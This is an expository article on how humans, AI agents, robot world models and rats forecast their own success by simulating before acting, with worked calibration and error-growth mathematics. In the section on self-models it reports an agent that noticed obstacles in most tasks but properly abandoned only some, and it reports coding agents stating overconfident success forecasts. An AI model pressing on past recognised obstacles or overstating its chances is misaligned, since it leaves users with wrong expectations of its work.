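# Predicting one's own success by simulating before acting, in humans and AI agents

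## What a forecast of one's own success requires

People often estimate how likely an attempt is to work before they make it, and engineers now ask AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many actions) to do the same. One way to make this estimate is to simulate the attempt, which means running through it step by step, in imagination or in a computer model, without acting. Psychologists and neuroscientists study simulation in people and animals. In AI, some programs learn to predict what a robot's camera will show after each movement, and language models (programs that produce text) can write out what they expect an action to lead to. Engineers call a single simulated run a rollout. Simulating in any of these ways does not guarantee that an agent will judge its chances well, and an agent can judge them well without simulating.

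### Two ways to forecast one attempt

A climber can forecast her success on a route she has never tried in two ways. She can trace the route from the ground, hold by hold, and judge whether her left hand will reach and whether her forearms will still have any strength at the overhang. Or she can go by her past results. She finished three of the last ten routes she tried at this grade, so her chance today is about 30%. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called these the internal and external approaches in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977). They are now better known as the inside view, which follows the steps of this attempt, and the outside view, which goes by how similar attempts turned out.

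Kahneman and Tversky thought the inside view tends towards optimism, partly because a plan can fail in many ways. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance that at least one happens may be large, and people do not intuitively account for this well. The outside view does not require predicting how the plan will fail. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, a later paper on risk taking, gives a similar explanation, that the inside view anchors predictions on plans and scenarios.

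In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recounts a case from his own experience. After a year of work on a school textbook, his team wrote down how long a finished draft would take, and the guesses ran from one and a half to two and a half years. The team's curriculum expert then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished, and that none of the others had needed less than seven years. He had known this history when he made his own guess, which was as hopeful as everyone else's. The book took eight years. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the forecast based on other teams a fluke, and one project would prove little anyway. He claims only that past cases supply a baseline, which can be adjusted for the details of the present case.

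The outside view is also difficult because the forecaster must decide which cases count as similar. The climber could count all routes of this grade, only those on this kind of rock, or only those she tried with a sore shoulder, and each choice would give her a different estimate. Narrowing the class removes cases that barely resemble hers, but it may leave only two to count.

A coding agent faces the same choice. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), agents read a bug report and the surrounding code, without running or changing anything, and estimated the chance that an agent built on the same language model would fix the bug. One agent estimated 72%, saying that the issue was well defined, the error message pointed to the problem and the fix followed patterns already in the code, but the attempted fix failed. An estimate based on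 past results would have been much lower, since the three language models in the experiment solved between 22% and 35% of its 100 tasks. The agent's reasons were all about this bug, but none was a step in an imagined repair, so an agent can discuss a case fluently and in detail without simulating anything.

### The five parts of a simulated forecast

An agent that simulates before acting needs five things to produce a numerical forecast, and a mistake in any of them can make the forecast inaccurate.

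A forecast of one's own success needs a starting state, which is the situation when the attempt begins. A climber looks at the rock and judges how tired her arms are. A robot's program starts from a camera image, and a language model starts from the text in its context, such as a bug report and the files it has opened.

To forecast its own success, an agent needs a world model, which it uses to predict what its actions will lead to. The psychologist Arnaud D'Argembeau (2021) writes in *Memory, Future Thinking, and the Self* that people build imagined events from remembered details and general knowledge of how such events go. In robotics, the world model is usually a neural network that generates the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's movements. A language model uses what it has learned from text. In every case, each predicted step is the starting point for the next,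 so small errors can grow.

The third part is a self-model, which is what the agent assumes about its own choices, skill and errors. The climber has to predict how she will climb when she is tired and frightened, rather than how the route could be climbed. She bases this on what she knows about herself, and her prediction may be too optimistic, since D'Argembeau reports that people picture good events in their future more vividly than bad ones. An agent with a separate world model has an advantage because it can run its actual policy, the rule by which it picks its next action, inside that model. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) describes a loop in which the policy receives a predicted observation and picks an action, then the world model predicts the next observation, and these steps repeat until the end. A language model can do something similar by writing its own next actions one at a time, but if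 it doesn't, it has only general beliefs about what it can do.

An agent's beliefs about its own behavior can be wrong in ways that are hard to anticipate. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 64 computer tasks that each had a hidden or open obstacle to completion. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 tasks, but it also abandoned the task properly and for the right reason in only 26. A self-model that assumed the agent stops whenever it sees that it should would have predicted its behavior badly.

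A forecast also needs a test of what counts as success. The climber must decide whether a rest on the rope still counts as an ascent. A world model that produces only video needs a judge to decide from the ending whether the attempt succeeded. The judge makes mistakes, so *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) checked its judge on 48 real robot episodes that people had already labelled. A coding agent may have to pass tests it has never seen, so a fix it considers correct may still fail. Some tasks are impossible. Chen and colleagues describe a request to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. A forecast therefore has to get right both whether the task can be done and whether this agent will do it.

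The last part of a forecast is turning imagined outcomes into a probability. Imagining a climb once gives only one outcome, either reaching the top or falling. A program can estimate the probability by repeating the simulation and counting the successes. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a world model generated videos of 90 sessions for each of six robot policies, the language model GPT-5 judged each video, and the share of successes became the policy's predicted success rate.

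People seldom estimate their chance of success by imagining many attempts and counting the successes. Kahneman and Tversky argue that they instead choose a number that matches the strength of their impression. For example, an editor who likes a manuscript more than 95% of others predicts that its sales will be in the top 5%, even though sales also depend on many other things. A sound estimate lies between the one that matches the impression and the average for similar books, and it should be closer to the average when the impression is a weaker predictor of sales. A language model can write out many simulations and count the successes, but it can also simply write "72%", in which case the number may not be based on any simulated outcome.

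### Choosing an action and estimating the chance

An agent that simulates its options to choose between them only needs to rank them correctly. If the climber overestimates her chances on the left-hand and right-hand lines by the same amount, she still picks the better one. But if she can also stay on the ground, the size of her estimates matters too, because overestimating both lines could lead her to climb when she shouldn't.

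MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, plays very strongly by searching through imagined moves in a model it has learned. Yet *What model does MuZero learn?* (Jinke He, 2023) found that the learned model does not evaluate unfamiliar policies well. The search still works because it is biased towards moves the program already favours, and the model is more accurate for those moves.

Robotics researchers also test mainly whether predicted success rates put policies in the right order. *GigaWorld-1* treats the correlation between predicted and real success rates as a key measure, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* reports a correlation of 0.98 across its six policies. But the correlation can be perfect even when every prediction is far too high, as when the predicted rates are 60%, 70% and 80% and the real rates are 20%, 30% and 40%. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026),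 two world models similarly made tasks look easier than they were on real robots, although the better one tracked the differences between policies more closely. That test was small, with five real runs per policy on each task.

The errors can also differ between policies. Two world models in *GroundedDream* (2026) overrated weak policies the most, which narrows the gaps used to choose between policies. In *PrimeSim* (2026), a comparison model instead underrated the three best of eight policies by 12 to 18 percentage points. The paper's main model ranked all eight correctly, and its predicted success rates were off by 2.8 points on average. One model can therefore both rank policies and predict their success rates, at least when a physics simulator stands in for the real world.

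### Confidence before and after

In-advance confidence is the probability of success that an agent states before an attempt, and after-the-fact confidence is the probability it states afterward that the attempt succeeded. Psychologists call these prospective and retrospective confidence. Someone who has just acted has evidence that a forecaster lacks, such as how quickly the answer came.

Fleming, Massoni and colleagues (2016), in *Metacognition about the past and future*, asked people which of two circles held more dots in 200 trials of constant difficulty. Participants rated their confidence after each answer and, before every fifth trial, their chance of getting the next one right. The ratings made afterwards distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the advance ratings, which did no better than chance. *But I Was So Sure!* (2016) found the same advantage for later ratings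 with anagrams. Otomo and Kawachi (2026), in *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*, tested 26 people and again found no clear sign that a person's advance ratings were higher before trials they got right than before trials they got wrong. However, people who gave higher ratings on average were also more accurate on average.

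Accurate confidence judgments after a task are therefore no evidence of good forecasting. The dot and pattern experiments are also weak evidence against simulation, because participants made their forecasts before seeing what they would have to judge and so had no starting state to simulate from.

### Scoring the forecasts

Researchers use several measures of forecast quality, and these measures can disagree. For example, an agent might forecast its success on ten tasks. It gives five of them a 0.9 probability of success and succeeds at three. It gives the other five a 0.7 probability and succeeds at one.

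Overconfidence is the mean forecast minus the success rate. The mean forecast is (5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.7) / 10 = 0.80 and the success rate is 4/10 = 0.40, so overconfidence is 0.40.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and the frequency of success. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the usual formula for expected calibration error (ECE), which groups forecasts by similar confidence and averages the absolute gap between mean confidence and success rate in each group, weighted by group size. In the 0.9 group the agent succeeds 60% of the time, a gap of 0.30. In the 0.7 group it succeeds 20% of the time, a gap of 0.50. Each group contains half the forecasts, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.40. This equals the agent's overconfidence because its confidence is too high in both groups. If its confidence were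 too low in one group, the two gaps would offset each other in the overconfidence measure but not in ECE.

Discrimination is the ability to tell successes from failures, and it is measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often one would win a bet that a randomly drawn success had a higher forecast than a randomly drawn failure. A tie counts as half a win, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies. Suppose an agent forecasts 0.9 for three of its four successes and two of its six failures, and 0.7 for the rest. Of the 24 pairs of a success and a failure, the success has the higher forecast in 3 × 4 = 12. The forecasts tie in (3 × 2) + (1 × 4) = 10 pairs, which count as 5 wins, and the failure has the higher forecast in the other two. AUROC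 is therefore 17/24 = 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. The agent's squared errors over the ten forecasts sum to 3 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9² + 1 × 0.3² + 4 × 0.7² = 3.70, for a score of 0.37. Forecasting 0.4 every time would give 4 × 0.6² + 6 × 0.4² = 2.40, for a score of 0.24.

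So the agent ranks its tasks clearly better than chance and still forecasts worse than a constant. Fleming and colleagues use a decomposition of the Brier score that shows where the loss arises. The variance of the outcomes contributes 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which is the constant forecaster's entire score. Miscalibration adds 0.5 × 0.30² + 0.5 × 0.50² = 0.17. Discrimination subtracts only 0.04, because the two groups' success rates each lie 0.2 from the average. If the agent had kept its ranking but stated the groups' actual success rates, 0.6 and 0.2, it would have beaten the constant.

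| | Agent: 0.9 and 0.7 | Always 0.4 | Same ranking: 0.6 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Brier score | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Real agents do this too. In the bug-fixing experiment of Kaddour and colleagues, the forecasts GPT-5.2-Codex made in advance had an AUROC of 0.62, with an uncertainty range that reaches down to 0.50, and a Brier score of 0.33. Forecasting its 35% success rate every time would have given a better Brier score of about 0.23. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that its own agents' confidence helps to rank cases but should not be read as a probability without recalibration.

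The constant forecaster also has a perfect ECE of zero, even though it cannot tell one task from another, so a low ECE alone does not show that a forecaster can. But when every trial is equally hard, as in the dot experiment, the best strategy is to state one's average success rate each time, and an AUROC of 0.5 does not indicate poor forecasting.

A good AUROC does not show how the agent made its forecasts. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small language-model agent to state its chance of eventual success at every step of a task, and AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three environments. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the output reached 0.79 to 0.86. In a further experiment, the trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it had much more difficulty telling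 a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An agent can learn that a kind of task is hard without simulating anything. Each study of such forecasts therefore has to establish whether the agent simulated and whether anyone checked its forecast against a real attempt.

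## What mathematics says about forecasts from simulation

Suppose an agent forecasts its success rate as the share of n simulated runs that succeed. This forecast can differ from the true success rate for several reasons, and fairly simple mathematics shows how each kind of error grows or shrinks.

### Splitting the error

One way to separate the errors is to start from real attempts and replace one part at a time with the agent's version. In an invented example, an agent would succeed in 36% of real attempts but forecasts a 73% success rate.

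| | Success rate | Error added |
|---|---|---|
| Real attempts | 0.36 | |
| The same agent, acting in its world model | 0.45 | world model, +0.09 |
| Its self-model, acting in its world model | 0.65 | self-model, +0.20 |
| The same runs, judged by its own success test | 0.70 | success test, +0.05 |
| Share of successes in 100 such runs | 0.73 | sampling, +0.03 |

A wrong starting state counts here as world-model error. The errors add up to 0.37, but they need not all be positive. If the world model makes the task too hard and the self-model overestimates the agent's ability, the two errors can offset each other, so an accurate forecast does not prove that its parts are accurate. Replacing the parts in another order would change the size of each error, though not the total. Selection adds another error if the agent forecasts several plans and acts on the one that looks best.

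More runs reduce only the sampling error. If each of n runs succeeds with probability p, the standard error of the forecast is √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.5 that is 0.05 with 100 runs and 0.005 with 10,000, while a person who imagines a single run has a standard error of 0.5. If the true rate is 0.5 but the rate inside the simulation is 0.6, the forecast will usually fall between 0.5 and 0.7 with 100 runs, and between 0.59 and 0.61 with 10,000. The extra runs make the forecast more precise, but on average it is still 0.1 too high. The formula also requires independent runs. An agent that guesses once where a hidden fault lies, and starts all 10,000 runs from that guess, learns only how it would do if the guess were right.

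Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, prove a related limit for agents that write several candidate programs and predict which will score best. However many rollouts the agent generates, its choices can't be better on average than the best choice its inputs allow, because a rollout computed from those inputs adds no evidence about the world. Simulation can still help the agent work out what its information implies. For example, a climber who has looked at every hold may not notice until she imagines the climb that she will reach the overhang with the wrong hand free. The limit no longer applies once the agent tries something for real, such as training a candidate program on a small part of the data.

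*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines a world model as a compression of how the physical world changes, built with finite computing resources. Such a model has to leave something out, so some error is probably unavoidable.

The effect of a faulty success test can be calculated from its error rates. If the test passes 10% of failed runs and rejects 10% of successful ones, a true success rate of 0.2 is measured as 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and a true rate of 0.9 is measured as 0.82. At 0.5 the two errors cancel. The test therefore overestimates agents that succeed less than half the time and underestimates those that succeed more often, but anyone who knows its error rates can correct for this.

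### Small mistakes about one's own reliability

Suppose a task has 50 steps, all of which must go right, and an agent gets each one right with probability 0.98, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing the task is 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. If the agent believes the per-step probability is 0.99, it will forecast 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61, even if its simulation is otherwise perfect. An error of one percentage point per step makes the forecast almost 25 percentage points too high.

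The same mistake matters less on a 10-step task, where the forecast success rate is 90% and the true rate is 82%. The gap is widest at about 69 steps, where the forecast is 50% and the true rate is 25%. At 200 steps the forecast is only 13%, but that is more than seven times the true rate.

An agent would need a lot of experience to discover the mistake. Over 500 steps, it should expect 10 errors, give or take about 3, if its reliability is 0.98, and 5 errors if its reliability is 0.99, so even 500 steps are barely enough to tell the two apart.

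*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same arithmetic to show that small gains in step accuracy greatly lengthen the tasks a language model can complete. An agent with a 0.98 chance of getting each step right has an even chance of completing about 34 steps in a row, and at 0.99 this rises to about 69. An agent that underestimates its error rate by half will therefore expect to complete tasks about twice as long as it can.

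### What the independence assumption hides

Multiplying reliabilities assumes that every error is fatal and that steps fail independently. If each of the 50 steps again fails in 2% of attempts, but not independently, the agent's success rate can be anywhere from 0% to 98%. It is 98% if all the failures have one cause, such as an expired password that blocks every step, because the same 2% of attempts then fail at every step. It is 0% if no attempt contains more than one failed step, because the failures are then spread over 50 × 2% = 100% of attempts.

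Recovery from errors also changes the result. An agent that notices and repairs half of its errors has an effective reliability of 0.99 per step, so the forecast of 0.61 would be correct after all. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. A contaminated run can become clean again if the agent detects the error, and otherwise it may fail. In this model, long-run survival depends mainly on the recovery rate. The paper also cites a collection of 2,518 runs in which agents rarely caught their own errors, so it would be unwise to assume a high recovery rate.

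Some errors may not matter. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that only about 5% to 10% of the word fragments a language model writes depend on distant context, and that long-run reliability depends on a few such fragments. If only 5 of the 50 steps were critical, the agent would succeed with probability 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90.

Real agents sometimes come close to the simple formula. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) examined tests by the research organisation METR of AI agents' success on tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a human needs. A constant chance of failure per minute fitted the results roughly as well as METR's more complicated curve. On this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 50% becomes 25%.

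Human participants in the same tests did better on long tasks than they would have with a constant chance of failure. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which would imply 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20% of those. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier failures. He also notes that the group mixed people of different ability, which produces the same pattern even if nobody corrects anything.

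Differences in task difficulty create a similar problem. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that common success curves, including ones that seem to show agents failing less often as a task goes on, can come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks that each have a constant failure rate. Repeated runs of the same task give more information. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, when about 60% would be expected if the runs were independent. An agent evidently fails some tasks nearly every time, for a reason that all its runs share.

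Zhao also tested whether step reliability stays the same in longer tasks. The language model Qwen3-8B worked through chains of simple arithmetic with 24 or 48 steps, and each short chain was the beginning of a long one. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when another 24 steps followed. Later experiments traced most of the difference to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. An agent that accurately measured its step reliability on short tasks, then multiplied it across the steps of a longer task to predict success, would be overconfident here.

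The formula can also overestimate success. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the model Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 0.758⁴ = 33% on tasks about four times as long, but it completed only 22% of those. The later parts of the long tasks must have been harder, or mistakes that were harmless in short tasks must have done harm in long ones. The paper suggests that agents persist in their errors, but that can't fully explain the shortfall, because the formula already counts a failure in any quarter of the task as a failure of the whole. Across all ten models, however, average success fell only from 76% to 51%, whereas the formula gives 34% for a model with the average short-task rate. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) likewise reports departures from the formula in both directions.

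### How prediction errors grow

So far each step has been either right or wrong. Many world models instead predict a quantity, such as the position of a robot's hand, and every prediction is slightly off. The next prediction starts from that wrong position, so the errors compound.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, derive a limit on how far the prediction can drift. Let sₙ be the real state after n steps, ŝₙ the predicted state, and eₙ the distance between them. Let Δ be the largest error the model can make in one step from a correct state. The Lipschitz constant L limits how fast differences grow, so that if two states are a distance d apart, the same action leaves them at most L × d apart. L can be below 1 for a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl, because different starting points converge, but it is above 1 for a pencil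 balanced on its tip.

Now imagine placing the real world in the predicted state ŝₙ₋₁ and taking the next action there. The result is at most L × eₙ₋₁ from the real state sₙ, because the two starting points were eₙ₋₁ apart. It is also at most Δ from the model's prediction ŝₙ, because the model and the world started from the same place. Adding the two distances gives

eₙ ≤ L × eₙ₋₁ + Δ.

The simulation begins in the correct state, so e₀ = 0. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives e₁ ≤ Δ, then e₂ ≤ Δ(1 + L), and after n steps

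eₙ ≤ Δ(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

The same argument works with the model's Lipschitz constant in place of the world's, so one can use whichever is smaller.

With a one-step error of 1 centimetre, the limit after 50 steps is about 10 centimetres at L = 0.9, 50 centimetres at L = 1 and 11.6 metres at L = 1.1. At L = 0.9 old errors fade, so the limit never exceeds 10 centimetres, however long the task is.

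These are worst cases, in which all the errors point in the same direction. If the errors at L = 1 were independent and equally likely to point either way, the typical drift after 50 steps would be about 7 centimetres (√50 × 1) instead of 50. The theorem also assumes a fixed sequence of actions. A policy that responds to observations can change how errors grow. Nearby states move back together if a robot corrects its aim after each movement, but they move apart if it overcorrects.

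Δ may be much larger inside a simulation than in tests on real data. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) note that a model can predict states that could never occur and must then predict onward from them, which it hasn't learned to do. The derivation above holds only if Δ also covers these impossible states. Asadi and colleagues address the problem by training models to predict several steps ahead directly from the starting state.

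A limit on distance still does not limit the error in the forecast. Two centimetres may not matter when a climber reaches for a wide ledge, but may determine whether she succeeds when she reaches for a small edge.

### From model error to the forecast

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced, avoids this difficulty by measuring the model's error in probabilities instead of distances. It concerns an agent that receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. The value of a policy is the expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a little below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. As Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it, the predicted value of any policy differs from its real value by at most

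ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

Here ε_R is the largest error in the predicted reward for a step, and ε_T is the largest error in the predicted probabilities of the next state, summed over all possible next states. An ε_T of 0.02 means that the model puts at most 1% of the probability on the wrong next states.

The term 1/(1 − γ) acts as the length of the task, and is 100 when γ = 0.99. The formula squares this length for errors in predicting the next state, because a model that predicts the wrong state early on also gets later rewards wrong. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this as the reason some programs run their learned models for fewer than ten steps at a time.

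Lee and colleagues show that when only the final outcome counts, the forecast is wrong by at most the number of steps times the share of probability misplaced per step, plus the error of the success test. With 50 steps and 1% misplaced per step, the forecast could be off by 0.5. Self-model error can add to the misplaced share. An agent that misjudges its own next action 1% of the time can misplace up to another 1% per step.

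Limits of this kind are often loose, partly because the usual proof counts some errors twice. It allows the model to misplace another 1% of all the probability at each step, including probability it has already misplaced. With γ = 0.99, ε_T = 0.02 and no reward error, the lemma allows an error of up to 99, although the highest possible value is 100. Lobel and Parr instead track the share of probability that the model has not yet misplaced. That share shrinks by at most 1% of itself per step, which lowers the limit from 99 to about 50.

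For a 50-step task with a single outcome, the same reasoning lowers the limit on the forecast's error from 0.5 to 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.39. No general formula can give a lower limit, because an error of this size is possible. If a task never fails in reality but the model gives it a 1% chance of failing at each step, the forecast probability of success is 0.61 and the true probability is 1.

The limits are also loose because they use the model's worst error anywhere. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a maze with four rooms and a model that is perfect in three of them and completely wrong in the fourth. The worst-case limit is useless here, yet the forecast for a route that avoids the fourth room is exactly right. The paper's own limit adds up the model's errors only over the states the policy visits.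 This fits He's finding that MuZero's learned model is more accurate for the moves the program already favours. A model's average accuracy on past data may therefore not carry over to a plan that leads somewhere unfamiliar.

A model that fits its data well can still forecast success poorly. Lee and colleagues construct an artificial case with two programs, which succeed 80% and 30% of the time. Each run's log contains one entry for success and ten irrelevant entries, which are positive 10% of the time for the better program and 90% for the worse. A model that must use a single rate for all of a program's entries fits these logs best with about 16% for the better program and 85% for the worse, so choosing the program with the higher predicted rate always selects the worse one. Real models are far more flexible, but real logs also contain many entries about progress and few about the final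 score.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

When an agent picks the plan with the highest forecast, that forecast tends to be too optimistic, even if the agent's forecasts are right on average. The agent is more likely to choose plans it has overrated and reject plans it has underrated, so the two kinds of error don't cancel out in the forecasts for the plans it chooses. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

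Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves that an agent's estimate for the plan it chooses is, on average, right or too high. Call the chosen plan C and the truly best plan B. The estimate for C is at least as high as the estimate for B, or the agent would not have chosen C. The true value of C is no higher than that of B, so the agent overestimates C by at least as much as it overestimates B. The estimate for B is right on average, because which plan is truly best does not depend on the estimates, so the estimate for C cannot be too low on average.

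Suppose an agent compares ten plans that would each succeed half the time, and its estimates of their chances have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. According to Smith and Winkler's figures, which Ben-Haim reprints, the highest of ten such estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the truth. The chosen plan's estimated chance of success would therefore average about 0.65. With two plans it would average 0.56, and with a thousand about 0.82. The agent loses nothing by choosing this plan, since all the plans are equally good, but it expects to succeed much more often than it will.

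The effect weakens when one plan is clearly better than the rest, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. They later corrected a simulation error that had made the disappointment look too small (Smith and Winkler, 2007). For plans with true rates of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and the same estimation error as before, the agent picks the best plan 73% of the time. Its forecast is about 5 points too high on average according to the corrected figures, compared with 2 points according to the original ones.

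An error that all the plans share, like the climber's equal overestimate of both lines, doesn't affect which plan is chosen, so it doesn't add to the curse. In the ten-plan example, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors would reduce the excess from 0.15 to 0.11.

Planning several decisions ahead involves many such choices. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, considers a decision tree in which chance determines which decision a person will face. Taking the highest estimate at each decision and averaging these estimates over the tree overstates the tree's overall value, even if each choice is sensible.

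If the errors come only from sampling, the agent can avoid the curse by simulating the chosen plan again and counting only the new runs. In the ten-plan example, 25 runs per plan would produce the standard deviation of 0.1 in each estimate, and new runs of the chosen plan would give an estimate of 0.5 on average. This does not help with errors in the world model, because they recur in the new runs.

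### Correcting the forecast for the choice

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior, which is what the agent would expect of such plans before simulating them. Suppose the true success rates of plans vary around a mean m with standard deviation τ, and the agent's estimates have errors with standard deviation σ. If both follow a normal distribution, the corrected forecast is

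m + (estimate − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

This gives a formula for Kahneman and Tversky's compromise between impression and average. The noisier the simulation, the closer the forecast should be to the average.

If all ten plans are known to be equally good, τ is 0 and the corrected forecast is 0.5, whatever the simulation showed. If their true success rates instead vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same as that of the errors, the best-looking plan has an average estimate of 0.72. The formula moves this halfway back to the mean, to 0.61, which is also the chosen plan's average success rate. The agent can therefore keep choosing the best-looking plan without overestimating, on average, its chance of success.

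But the correction works only if the agent knows how wrong its estimates tend to be. If it believes σ is 0.05 when σ is really 0.1, it forecasts 0.67 instead of 0.61. If its world model also makes every plan look 0.1 better than it is, and the agent doesn't know this, even the right value of σ removes only half of that bias. An overconfident agent may well underestimate its errors and so correct too little.

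Ben-Haim raises this problem when he asks of the probability distributions, "where do you get these pdf's?" One answer is to estimate them from past cases. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) uses priors estimated from data to correct results from randomised experiments when those results look good enough to act on. An agent could do something similar with a record of its forecasts and their outcomes, if the past cases resemble the new one.

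Theory can identify the errors a simulated forecast may contain and show how they grow with the number of steps or plans, but their size in a particular brain or machine depends on Δ, L, σ and the agent's real reliability, which have to be measured. Measurements from real attempts have sampling error too. If the true success rate is 0.5, the rate observed in 100 attempts has a standard error of 0.05, so even 100 attempts are barely enough to show that a forecast of 0.6 is too high.

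## Brain recordings of replay before a choice

Researchers must find a simulation in the brain before they can measure its errors. Neuroscientists have looked mainly in the hippocampus, a brain structure that people need for remembering events. Patients with damage there also struggle to imagine future events. Most of the recordings come from rats, because researchers can record through fine wires in a rat's hippocampus while the animal runs a maze for food.

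### Reading a path from cell activity

Many cells in the hippocampus fire mainly when an animal is in one part of its surroundings. Neuroscientists call them place cells, and the area where a cell fires is its place field. An experimenter can record many of these cells while a rat runs about, map where each one fires, and then use the maps to estimate which place a burst of firing corresponds to.

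The usual method is Bayesian decoding. Suppose cell A fires 20 times a second in the left arm of a maze and once a second in the right arm, while cell B does the reverse. In a 20-millisecond window, A should fire 0.4 times on average if the activity corresponds to the left arm, and 0.02 times if it corresponds to the right. If A fires once in that window and B stays silent, the left arm is 20 times as likely as the right, so the probability of the left arm is about 95%. This assumes the arms were equally likely beforehand and the cells fire independently at random. Decoding successive windows gives a series of places, which may form a path.

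While the rat is running, experimenters can check the decoded position against the real one. The typical error was under 5 centimetres in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan* (Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues, 2021). When the rat stops, the decoded position often moves away from the animal, especially during sharp-wave ripples. These are bursts of fast electrical oscillation that last 50 to 100 milliseconds and occur in sleep, rest, grooming and eating (Pfeiffer, 2018, *The content of hippocampal “replay”*). *On the use of cognitive maps* (Johnson, 2008) shows one recording in which a rat sits at a feeder while the decoded position passes through the whole maze in 220 milliseconds. The rat takes 10 to 12 seconds to run the maze.

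Neuroscientists call this replay, though Pfeiffer thinks the word is too narrow because the cells can also fire in reverse order, trace a path through a different environment the rat visited earlier, or combine parts of separate journeys into a route the rat has never run.

Researchers cannot check a replayed path against the rat's position, because the rat is somewhere else. Johnson instead proposes testing whether cells with similar place fields fire at similar times. Researchers also shuffle the data, for example by randomly swapping place fields among the cells, and measure how often an equally smooth path appears by chance. Such a test can show that the cells fired in a meaningful order, but not what the animal used that order for, if anything.

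### Sequences that run ahead of the rat

Some of the first evidence for looking ahead came from experiments that Adam Johnson and David Redish published in 2007, which Johnson also describes in his thesis. In one maze, rats had to get through four T-shaped junctions to reach food. In another, a tone signalled which way to turn at a single junction. When a rat paused at a choice point, place cells sometimes fired although the rat was outside their place fields. Decoding showed that this firing was coordinated, and that the decoded position swept ahead of the rat into the paths it could take. These sweeps accompanied vicarious trial and error, in which a rat at a junction looks one way and then the other. They occurred during theta, a slower rhythm of around 8 cycles a second, and not during ripples, so they are related to replay but are not strictly replay.

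Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019) later found in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus* that hippocampal activity can alternate at 8 Hz between representing two upcoming paths. Neuroscience News reported in *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths* that the alternation grew stronger as rats neared the junction but did not appear to control which way they went.

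Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, found a closer link to behaviour. Four rats searched an arena two metres square with 36 wells in its floor. They alternated between finding liquid chocolate in an unpredictable well and returning for more to a home well, which changed only between days. In the first 19 trials of each day, every trip home began from a different well, so the rat had no practised route to repeat. The researchers recorded 103 to 250 cells at once.

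Before the rat set off, the replayed paths ended at the home well more often than at any other well. They were also closer to the route the rat was about to take than to the one it had just taken, and this held on the 19 new trips too. When the rat went somewhere other than home, the replayed paths matched that route and included the home well less often.

These rats had little reason to doubt that they would get home, because nothing blocked their way. Pfeiffer and Foster leave open whether rats could use such sequences to find the best route around barriers.

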